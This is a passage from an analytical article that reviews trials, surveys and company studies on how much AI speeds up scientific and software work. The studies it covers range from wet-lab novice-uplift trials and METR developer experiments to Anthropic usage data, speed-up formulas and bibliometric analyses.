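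After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial (the core three, plus one on basic skills and one on measurement) in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit. A large benefit looks unlikely for these models and users, and it remains possible that AI doesn't help them at all.

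An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had only ten participants, all employees with no wet-lab experience. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report that three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 completed a common procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of AI about a quarter of the time. The paper gives the totals after a second attempt as four with AI and three without, but the attempts it describes add up to only two successes without AI. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

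The pilot's observations are more useful than its numerical results. While preparing the pilot, the team tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, but its instructions to volunteers often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text-based o1 didn't have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

### Test scores, forecasts and bad advice

The Active Site result surprised many people because models had done so well on tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. Participants in the Active Site trial could use o3.

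Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them, including 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

| Group | Without AI | With AI |
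|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists predicted the success rates least accurately, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, which is closer to the trial's pooled estimate than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. With only 17 virologists, this could easily be chance.

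Novices gain much more from AI when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so novices often failed to get the best available answers even on tasks with no lab work.

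The effect may be smaller in the lab because lab work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. People in the AI group may also have asked poor questions. Two in five of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem.

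Bad advice was another cause. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND read participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One core task required participants to work out, on a computer, which pieces of DNA to join and how. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so hands-on skill seemed to be the obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 41% finished the task.

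That figure may overstate how well the others would have done with a correct plan, because the 29 may already have been more capable. Even so, models caused some failures by wrongly answering a question that required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger benefit. But after learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

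### Feedback on 31,020 preprints

A much larger experiment did involve working researchers. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, studied 31,020 preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) from the first half of 2024. For about half of the preprints, chosen at random, the authors received an email with a link to an AI-written review, suggestions for a new title and a grammar check. The other authors received nothing. Over the next month, preprints in the emailed group averaged 0.005 more revisions than the others.

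This is a relative rise of 12.55%, which sounds larger because authors seldom revise a preprint in any given month. The two figures imply about 0.040 revisions per paper without the feedback and 0.045 with it, or one extra revision for every 200 papers. That comes to roughly 80 extra revisions across the 15,542 papers whose authors got an email.

The average includes authors who never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments was probably larger. But the email itself may have prompted some revisions by reminding authors of corrections they had meant to make. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by sending the control group an email without comments, but they thought people would dismiss it as spam.

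The effect was clearest for early-career authors, authors with fewer well-cited papers and those outside English-speaking countries. For more established authors and those in English-speaking countries, the estimates were small and the true effect could be zero. AI comments may be most useful to people who have few colleagues to ask.

Even a large rise in revisions would be weak evidence of progress. Fixing a comma and withdrawing a false theorem each count as one revision, and a paper that was already correct needs none. An exploratory comparison found somewhat more substantive changes in the group that got feedback, but didn't establish whether their papers became more accurate. A better experiment would use papers with known errors and count how many the authors corrected.

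Researchers who try AI feedback tend to like it. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) cites pilots at two computer science conferences in which 92.1% of participants found the feedback helpful, and 35.4% of theory-paper authors said it revealed gaps that took more than an hour to fix. The pilots used newer AI than the preprint experiment, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. But the figures are self-reported and don't show how many of the gaps a co-author or reviewer would have found anyway.

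### Developers who felt faster

The clearest evidence that people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work comes from a software trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

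Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

The measured times also came from the developers, who recorded how long they spent on each task. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but misjudged how the time a task took compared with the time needed for a version they never did. Some said that using AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for taking less time, though the trial didn't test this explanation.

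Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think AI was of little help to people who knew their code so well, and caution that the slowdown may not apply to smaller projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

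In August 2025, METR began a second trial, using newer AI tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

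The measured benefit of AI can be much smaller than the real one if developers leave the tasks where it helps most out of a trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, or 26% of the total. If the developer leaves those two out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate, but can't tell by how much. It also had trouble measuring how long tasks took when developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

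Three older trials at companies point to a clear gain. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines data from them on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. In 2022 and 2023, the companies randomly chose who got GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, and who had to wait. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks a week. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

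The 26% applies to people who used Copilot, not to everyone who was offered it. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up. Cui and colleagues therefore used the random invitations to estimate the effect on users. If an offer raises a group's average output by 10% and leads 40% of the group to use the tool, the gain per user is roughly 25%. This method works only if the offer affects output by getting people to use the tool and in no other way. Two of the paper's authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

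| Trial | Developers | AI tools | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 | 2022–23 | 26% more tasks completed | 6% to 46% more |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 | Early 2025 | 19% more time per task | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, original developers | 10 | From August 2025 | 18% less time per task | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, new developers | 47 | From August 2025 | 4% less time per task | 15% less to 9% more |

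The company trials and METR's first trial differ in who took part and what they measured. At Microsoft, recent hires and junior staff showed clear gains from Copilot, but longer-serving and senior developers did not. METR's developers were all experts on their own code. The company trials also counted completed tasks, a number developers can raise by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before randomisation.

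Scientists may fall into either category, depending on the task. A doctoral student new to an analysis program resembles the junior staff at Microsoft, while a researcher fixing a program they have maintained for years is more like METR's developers.

### The withdrawn materials paper

MIT says the data in one high-profile study of AI and productivity cannot be trusted. The study, a November 2024 preprint by an MIT doctoral student, had seemed to provide the missing evidence about professional scientists. It claimed that teams with an AI tool for materials research discovered 44% more materials at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*.

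Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that The Economist, The Wall Street Journal and the European Central Bank referred to the result, and that two leading MIT economists praised it. The February 2025 draft of the Copilot paper cited it as evidence that AI can help the most productive workers most.

MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) that it had asked for the paper's withdrawal after a confidential review and had "no confidence in the veracity of the research". The 44% figure therefore provides no evidence, though it may still appear in work that relies on those early citations. The paper was also about a specialised tool rather than a general-purpose model.

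A paper can describe a sound design and still rest on bad data. Active Site registered its main outcome before its trial began, and its method of analysis before anyone knew which participants were in which group. METR published the data from its first developer trial, so others can check the slowdown. The materials paper was a single preprint about an unnamed company, and readers had no comparable way to check its central claim.

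### Trials of working scientists

No public trial appears to have compared trained scientists with and without general-purpose AI in a wet lab. The closest study from 2026 is *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (Alimena, 2026), a programming experiment in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers each worked both with and without AI. The typical participant completed more than twice as much of a task with AI, but median scores on technical questions about the finished code fell from 100% to 87.5%. A scientist who understands an analysis less well is more likely to miss a mistake in it, and a measure of speed would not reflect this harm until someone found the mistake.

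Otherwise, the evidence on working scientists consists mainly of their own estimates. In a Google survey by Codreanu and colleagues, scientists estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. For *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists wrote a report with an AI assistant, and all said it had made the work at least twice as fast. About half put the speed-up at two to three times and almost a third at more than ten times. Estimates that far apart for the same project are hard to trust, even if the scientists worked on different parts of it. METR (2026) considers surveys a useful complement to experiments but warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

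Trials of experts are harder to run than trials of novices because experts are scarce and expensive, and many will refuse to give up AI for long. Their results are also harder to judge, because there is no standard protocol to compare original research with. By the time results appear, the models are out of date. Active Site published its results six months after its trial ended, and four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of lab work alone.

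Even so, a useful trial looks feasible. The participants could be doctoral students and postdocs who already know the relevant methods, and the trial could work as follows:

1. Each scientist spends a week on each of two projects of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without. A random draw decides which project gets AI and which comes first.
2. The organisers set the projects, so nobody can hold back the ones that suit AI. They also pay well enough that a week without AI is acceptable.
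3. As in the shadow evaluations, each project asks a question that another team has answered but not yet published, so assessors can judge whether a scientist got it right.
4. The main outcome is the time taken to reach a correct result, including all the time spent checking the AI's work. The assessors don't know who had AI.
5. The scientists estimate the time saved before they start and again when they finish, to measure the gap between felt and actual speed.
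6. Models also attempt the projects alone, in case people are getting in their way.

A trial should start with a pilot to find projects that about half of the scientists can finish without AI. If almost nobody can finish without AI and it helps only a little, hardly anyone in either group will finish, as happened to Active Site. Romero-Severson and colleagues do advise choosing tasks that hard, so that any uplift stands out. They also suggest dividing the work into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which would reduce the risk that few people finish anything.

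The trial would not have to be very large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, two separate groups would each need about

16 × (σ / δ)²

people, where σ is the spread of working times on a logarithmic scale and δ is the size of the effect on the same scale. Suppose σ is 0.6, so that a fairly slow scientist takes about 1.8 times as long as a typical one, and AI cuts the time by a quarter, which makes δ about 0.29. Each group would then need about 70 people, or 140 in all. Having every scientist work both ways removes the differences between people. If those account for half of the variation in working times, about 35 scientists would be enough.

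Such a trial would measure uplift on projects that last a week. To measure it on longer projects, funders could choose laboratories at random and, for a year, give them better models, more computing credit and training, much as Microsoft invited a random half of its developers to use Copilot. No laboratory would have to give up the AI it already uses, so fewer would refuse to take part. But the trial would measure only the benefit of extra AI, which may be much less than the benefit of having any AI at all.

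Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. A co-author, writing for METR, says most of that cost is fixed and proposes running such trials about twice a year. Once a team has recruited its participants, adding another model is straightforward.

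## How much time do scientists save, and does it shorten projects?

No one has run a trial like that yet, so most of the evidence on working scientists comes from AI companies, which can see how people use their products. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a large study between September and November 2026. Scientists told Google and OpenAI that AI saves them a lot of time. But none of the three studies tracked whether projects finished sooner, and saving time on desk work may not shorten an experiment.

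### Three company studies

Codreanu and colleagues, who work mainly at Google and Google DeepMind, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them just under seven hours a week on average. The team recruited respondents through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, as Hall points out. Only 7% said they rarely or never use AI.

For OpenAI, Liao and colleagues analysed messages from a more select group, 1,819 postdoctoral researchers and faculty members who had applied for free access to the company's latest models. In a separate survey, 251 scientists said ChatGPT lets them complete research tasks nearly twice as fast, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*. They thought that without it, programming would take almost three times as long and coming up with ideas twice as long. Scientists who expect little from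 AI are unlikely to apply for such a plan. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports another criticism from outside researchers, that an automatic tool sorted the messages by task and nobody checked the results, in order to protect users' privacy.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) relies mostly on usage records. A language model classified 207,049 research sessions from August and September, about 129,000 in the ordinary Claude app and 78,000 in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It assigned each session to one of 7,262 tasks in SciNet, a catalogue of scientific work that also estimates how long researchers spend on each task. Park's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) reports that the classifier chose the right field for 83% of 5,000 invented transcripts and the right task for 69%. The results for broad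 categories are therefore more reliable than those for single tasks. The sample contains only personal subscriptions, so it leaves out scientists who use Claude through an employer's account. Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists. All of them were active users of AI, and most worked in the life and health sciences, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026).

Each company studied its own product and has an obvious interest in finding large savings. Fifteen of the Google study's 18 authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, and all three of the OpenAI study's authors work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor. However, the companies also published results that don't help sell AI, such as the time scientists lose to checking its output, and nobody outside the companies has the usage records. I would worry more about the samples than about this conflict of interest.

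 All three surveys probably contain too many enthusiasts, so the average scientist is likely to save less than the people who answered.

### What scientists use AI for

Anthropic compared the share of research time that scientists spend on each activity with its share of sessions:

| Activity | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
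| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Gathering data takes more research time than any other activity in the table but accounts for less than an eighth of the sessions. Much of this work is physical. Scientists seldom used Claude to collect clinical or biochemical data, but collecting data online sometimes made up a larger share of sessions than of research time. Drafting manuscripts was the most common single task in both products.

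The scientists in Anthropic's survey rated ideas and data gathering as especially important to their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Of the activities in the table, these are the two for which they used Claude least relative to the time the work takes. The low figure for ideas may partly be due to the tool. In Claude Science, ideas and hypotheses make up about 8% of sessions.

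But the share of sessions is a poor measure of time saved. A biologist might spend a month collecting blood samples after one session on how to store them, then open 20 sessions to write up the results. The time shares are also estimates, because SciNet's catalogue was built with a language model and then checked against published papers and laboratory protocols. The gap for data gathering is large enough that moderate errors in these estimates would not remove it.

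### Seven hours, less the checking

A scientist who saves seven hours in a 40-hour week finishes the usual work in 33 hours. If scientists fill the other seven hours with similar work, they get about 21% more done. That is a substantial gain, but much smaller than the doubling of speed in OpenAI's survey.

Both figures can be right because OpenAI asked about research tasks done with ChatGPT, while the Google figure covers a whole week. Suppose AI halves the time some tasks take. A scientist who used it on tasks that would otherwise take 14 hours a week would save seven hours, and the rest of their work would take as long as before.

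Scientists spend some of the time they save on checking AI output. Of the scientists in the Google survey who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already exclude checking time, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking has just over five hours left, enough for about 15% more work. About 45% of the scientists in OpenAI's survey said having to check or correct answers limited ChatGPT's usefulness.

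Checks take longer in some fields than in others, and Codreanu told Hall that this affects how useful AI can be in each field. Liao and colleagues found that, within the same kind of task, scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. The time saved on routine work may therefore be a poor predictor of the time saved on the hardest parts of a project.

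All of these figures depend on scientists' estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and an error that large would be enough to cancel out the seven hours. Scientists' forecasts are even harder to check. Al Bayan reports that about half of the scientists in OpenAI's survey thought AI could bring some discoveries forward by three to six years.

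Even if scientists save time, their projects may not get shorter. Scientists in the Google survey said they put most of the saved time back into research. They may use it to finish their current project sooner, do it more thoroughly or start another one. Starting another project could increase a laboratory's output without producing any single result sooner.

### More hypotheses than tests

Forty-one per cent of the scientists in the Google survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. As with Co-Scientist's lists of drugs, more ideas help a laboratory learn faster only if AI also speeds up the tests or helps scientists choose better ideas to test.

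The survey can't show that AI caused the backlogs, because laboratories could also have fallen behind after losing staff or funding. Most of the scientists did not report a growing backlog. But the answers fit Anthropic's usage records, which show that scientists use AI much more for analysis and writing than for gathering data. If AI speeds up the work before and after an experiment, the experiment will take up a larger share of the project's time.

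### Why the whole project speeds up less

By the formula from the chemist's example, a project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) when AI makes a share *s* of it *k* times as fast. Take a project in which 40% of the time goes on physical work that AI can't speed up, so *s* is 0.6. Doubling the speed of everything else makes the project 1.4 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up makes it 2.2 times as fast. If AI did all the other work instantly, *s*/*k* would fall to zero and the project would be

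1 / 0.4 = 2.5

times as fast. No improvement in the model's analysis or writing could take it past that limit. Most of the possible gain has already arrived by the time AI is ten times as fast as a person, and from then on the laboratory work decides how long the project takes.

If physical work that AI can't speed up took only 4% of a project's time, the project could finish at most 25 times faster. A laboratory could therefore use the same model as well as a statistics department does and still speed up its projects much less.

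The limit of 2.5 may still be too high for many laboratory projects, because their length depends on waiting time as well as working hours. Suppose cells take four weeks to grow, and a scientist spends those weeks analysing earlier results. If AI finishes the analysis in an afternoon, the scientist gains almost four weeks for other work, but the experiment still ends on the same day. Waiting limits the speed of clinical trials most of all.

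Some laboratories produce more data than they can interpret. Iain Cheeseman's group at the Whitehead Institute and MIT disables thousands of genes across tens of millions of human cells and photographs them. Software then groups genes whose loss has similar effects. Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) reports that Cheeseman used to spend hundreds of hours interpreting these groups alone. A single experiment can produce hundreds of groups, and laboratories never investigate most of them.

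Matteo Di Bernardo, a doctoral student in the lab, built a Claude-based system that suggests what the genes in each group have in common and which ones deserve more study. It also gives a confidence level for each finding, which helps Cheeseman decide what to follow up. Analysis was the bottleneck here, so speeding it up should bring results sooner, even though the data came from a wet lab. Anthropic doesn't report project times from before and after the change, so the size of the gain is unknown.

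In AI research, individual productivity gains may not speed up overall progress by the same amount. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model considered themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But since October 2025, an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models has risen only 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

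By the formula, speeding up about half the work 12-fold would produce an overall gain of 1.9. The staff may also have overestimated their productivity, since METR gathered their estimates from interviews and informal polls. The figures also cover different periods, as the 12-fold speed-up is for a very recent model and the 1.9 is for a whole year. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half the speed-up. Progress could accelerate further as the newer models come into use. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of a bottleneck big enough to prevent further progress.

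### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's study also estimates how much more research AI could make possible. The most detailed account is 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). The calculation has four steps:

1. A language model compared SciNet's tasks in pairs and judged which of the two AI could do better. The results gave each task a capability score, much like a chess rating.
2. Anthropic used the scores to assign each task a level of AI involvement, from none to full automation. The survey of scientists had used the same five levels.
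3. Adding up the tasks gave the share of research hours that AI could take over in each field. It ranged from 27% to 52%, with a median of 38%.
4. An economic model converted the saved hours into extra research output, allowing for the cost of AI and for work that AI can't do.

In the first scenario, every researcher uses today's AI wherever it is capable enough. In the others, AI takes over 75% or 100% of non-physical work.

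| Field | Today's AI, used everywhere | 75% of non-physical work | All non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times the output | About 7 times | 15–16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | About 8 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2–3 times | 3–4 times |

Chemistry gains less because so much of the work is physical. In chemistry, biomedicine, agriculture and materials science, physical tasks take up 38% to 41% of research hours, compared with about 4% in most other fields. The arts involve little physical work, but they gain even less than chemistry in the first scenario, at 1.35 times the output, because much of the work is interpretation, which is hard to mark automatically and so hard to train a model to do. In the last scenario, which assumes AI has overcome this difficulty, the arts catch up with computer science.

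Park points out that these are scenarios, not forecasts. Even the first one doesn't measure what is happening now, since many scientists don't use AI for everything it can do. So Anthropic has not found that computer science is moving 1.96 times as fast as it would without AI. The capability scores are also a language model's estimates of what AI does well, and different scores would change every figure in the table.

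The median of 38% applies only to research tasks, and SciNet estimates that scientists spend 63.4% of their time on other work, such as teaching and reviewing. AI would therefore take over 38% of the remaining 36.6%, which is about 14% of the whole week, or 5.6 hours of a 40-hour week. 新智元 converts the median into nearly two days of a five-day week, which is far too much because it applies the percentage to all work. Scientists told Google that they already save more than 5.6 hours a week, but they may have been counting help with teaching and other non-research work, or overestimating.

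The figure of 15 to 16 comes from an assumption about prices. Anthropic assumes that a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30, and that the agent needs 0.2 hours to do an hour of a researcher's work. Replacing an hour of human work therefore costs $6, and

$95 / $6 ≈ 16

If the agent cost half as much, the maximum would double to about 32. The calculation shows how much research could be done on a given budget. Completing sixteen studies for the price of one would be an enormous gain, but each might still take months.

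In laboratory fields, Anthropic's model gives a larger gain than the simple formula allows. With 40% physical work, and AI doing the rest at a sixteenth of the cost, the formula gives

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/16) ≈ 2.3

whereas Anthropic gets 3 to 4. The formula assumes that every finding needs as much laboratory work as before. In Anthropic's model, researchers shift their effort towards the steps AI can't do, such as running experiments, while AI supplies far more analysis than they could previously afford. If the extra planning and analysis make each experiment more informative, a finding will need fewer hours in the laboratory.

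Economists describe how easily one kind of work can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the mix of work is fixed and the simple formula applies. At 0.5, a common choice for work that is hard to replace, the gain becomes

1 / (0.4 + 0.6 × √(1/16))² = 1 / 0.55² ≈ 3.3

which is within Anthropic's range. The difference between 2.3 and 3.3 thus depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. That is plausible when a simulation can rule out a bad design, but much less so when a regulator requires a trial of a fixed size.

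The agents in Epoch AI's tests were also a long way from fully automating non-physical work. Still, 40% of the scientists Anthropic surveyed expect AI to complete whole projects by itself by 2030, and 64% expect it by 2035. These scientists actively use AI, so their forecasts could be too optimistic, but people have often underestimated AI's progress.

### Choosing better experiments

The simple formula leaves out the possibility that AI reduces the number of experiments a project needs. If one candidate in 20 works, a laboratory that tests them one at a time will need 20 tests on average to find one that works. If AI helps it choose better candidates, so that one in 10 works, it will need 10 tests on average. If each test still takes two weeks, the average search will take 20 weeks instead of 40.

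Better choices also make success more likely on a fixed budget. With money for 20 tests, the laboratory's chance of finding at least one success rises from

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

to

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If AI improves the success rate by a factor of *h*, and all the physical work consists of such tests, the project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*)/*h* + *s*/*k*)

If physical work takes up 40% of a project's original time and everything else becomes instant, doubling the success rate raises the maximum speedup from 2.5 times to 5 times. Even if AI didn't speed up the other work at all (*k* = 1), doubling the success rate would make the project 1.25 times as fast.

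The best evidence that general-purpose models might shorten projects comes from AI research. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it. They collected 2,653 records of experiments that had changed how an AI model was built, trained or run. The experiments had used nearly 172,000 hours of processor time, or about 65 hours each, so avoiding a bad one would save a significant amount of money.

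Claude Opus 5 received a description of each set-up and a proposed change, such as a different mixture of training data, and predicted how much the change would help. The team compared its ranking of the changes with the actual ranking using rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Claude averaged 0.51 across five set-ups without any past results. It averaged 0.77 when it had records of earlier experiments on the same set-up, and it also beat two standard statistical methods that had the same records.

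Records from other set-ups also helped, but less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test on five language models. Such records can also mislead. A change to an optimiser called Muon, which adjusts a model's weights during training, had mostly helped elsewhere, so a statistical method that looks for similar past experiments predicted an improvement. But the new set-up already used Muon, and the change made it worse. Without any records, Claude had predicted this result almost exactly, so its general knowledge was more useful here than a superficial match with past cases.

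Wang and colleagues then tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. Claude chose three experiments from each group of 16. With records from the same set-up, it lost an average of 58% less improvement by missing the best candidate. In a longer test, Claude chose 24 experiments over several rounds. The best improvement it found was 15.8% larger when it started with records from the same set-up, and 11.6% larger with records from other set-ups.

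The 15.8% figure doesn't measure time saved, which would depend on how many more experiments Claude would have needed to reach the same result without the records. The comparison was between Claude with and without the records, so it doesn't show whether an experienced researcher would have chosen better than either. AI experiments also suit this method unusually well, because each one ends in a clear score and leaves a complete digital record of what changed.

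Giving a model the records helped more than using a stronger model or letting it reason for longer. The team tried 13 models on one set-up, and the weakest model with records ranked experiments better than the strongest without them. Letting a model reason for much longer raised its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records raised it to 0.89. If the same holds in biology, a laboratory might gain more from keeping good records of its failed experiments than from waiting for the next model. Published papers are a poor substitute for such records because they omit many failures.

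Genentech's tests of ways to choose genes already provide some support from biology. The Lundberg Lab at Stanford has designed a test against human experts. The lab runs small screens that disable a few hundred genes at a time and can cost more than $20,000 each, so choosing the wrong genes is expensive. Graduate students and postdocs usually build the list in a shared spreadsheet, adding genes they remember or have read about.

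The lab is comparing experts' choices of genes with Claude's. Claude works from a map of the cell's molecules that shows, for example, which proteins bind together. The team chose primary cilia, antenna-like structures on cells, because scientists know so little about them that Claude is unlikely to have read the answer. A screen of the whole genome, which the lab had not yet run as of January 2026, will show which genes affect cilia. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, Claude finds 150 of 200 such genes and the experts find 80, which would nearly double what the lab learns from a screen of the same size.

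## Does a rise in papers mean faster science?

Nobody can measure directly how fast a field is learning, so researchers who study science count things that usually go along with progress. Every one of these measures can rise without any gain in knowledge:

| Measure | What a rise should mean | How it can rise without more knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | More results | Authors split one study into several papers, or publish trivial or wrong ones |
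| Citations | More work that others build on | Reference lists get longer |
| Breadth of topics | More questions under study | Researchers spread out and answer none of them |
| Replication rate | More findings that hold up | Researchers stick to safe, obvious claims |
| Patents | More useful inventions | Companies file patents to block competitors |
| Expert judgement | More important discoveries | Experts follow fashions in their field |

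Expert judgement comes closest to measuring scientific progress, but it arrives late. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of Nobel Prizes, which found that the share of winning discoveries published in the 20 years before the award fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. Great discoveries may have become rarer, or committees may take longer to recognise them, but in either case we can't use prizes to judge whether science sped up in 2026.

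### AI in 41 million papers

The largest study of AI and scientific output is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in January 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team trained BERT, a small language model, to detect from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75%.

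Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Much of this gap probably reflects who counts as an AI user. The study counts anyone who has published at least one AI paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If every paper had a 1% chance of involving AI, a scientist with ten papers would have about a 10% chance of counting as a user, and one with 100 papers would have a 63% chance. Users would therefore be more productive on average even if AI had no effect.

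The team also compared scientists with similar records in their first three years, some of whom then took up AI. By their tenth year, the AI users were publishing only 9.6% more papers than the others and receiving 24% more citations. Hao and colleagues think AI contributed to this remaining advantage, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause. For example, a scientist who joined a richer laboratory in the third year might have started using AI and published more because of the move.

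The study's other main finding is that AI research covers a narrower range of topics. The team used a second language model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, and measured the distance from each set's centre to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for AI papers.

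Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. They conclude that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study, but this doesn't follow, because adding a narrow set of papers to a broad one doesn't make the whole narrower. Science narrows only if AI draws researchers away from other topics. That may be happening, since AI papers are more common on topics with plenty of data, and this link has grown stronger over time. But AI papers may also look similar simply because they share a method and its vocabulary, as might papers that all rely on electron microscopes. The team compared AI with nanotechnology on citations, but not on breadth of topics.

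The last headline figure measures engagement. Papers that cite the same earlier work cited one another 22% less often when that work used AI. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" of researchers who work on the same popular topics and may duplicate each other's results. A more benign explanation is that researchers cite many AI papers for a tool. A geologist and a cancer researcher who use the same image-recognition method have little reason to cite each other. In line with this, papers that cite an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics than papers that cite other work.

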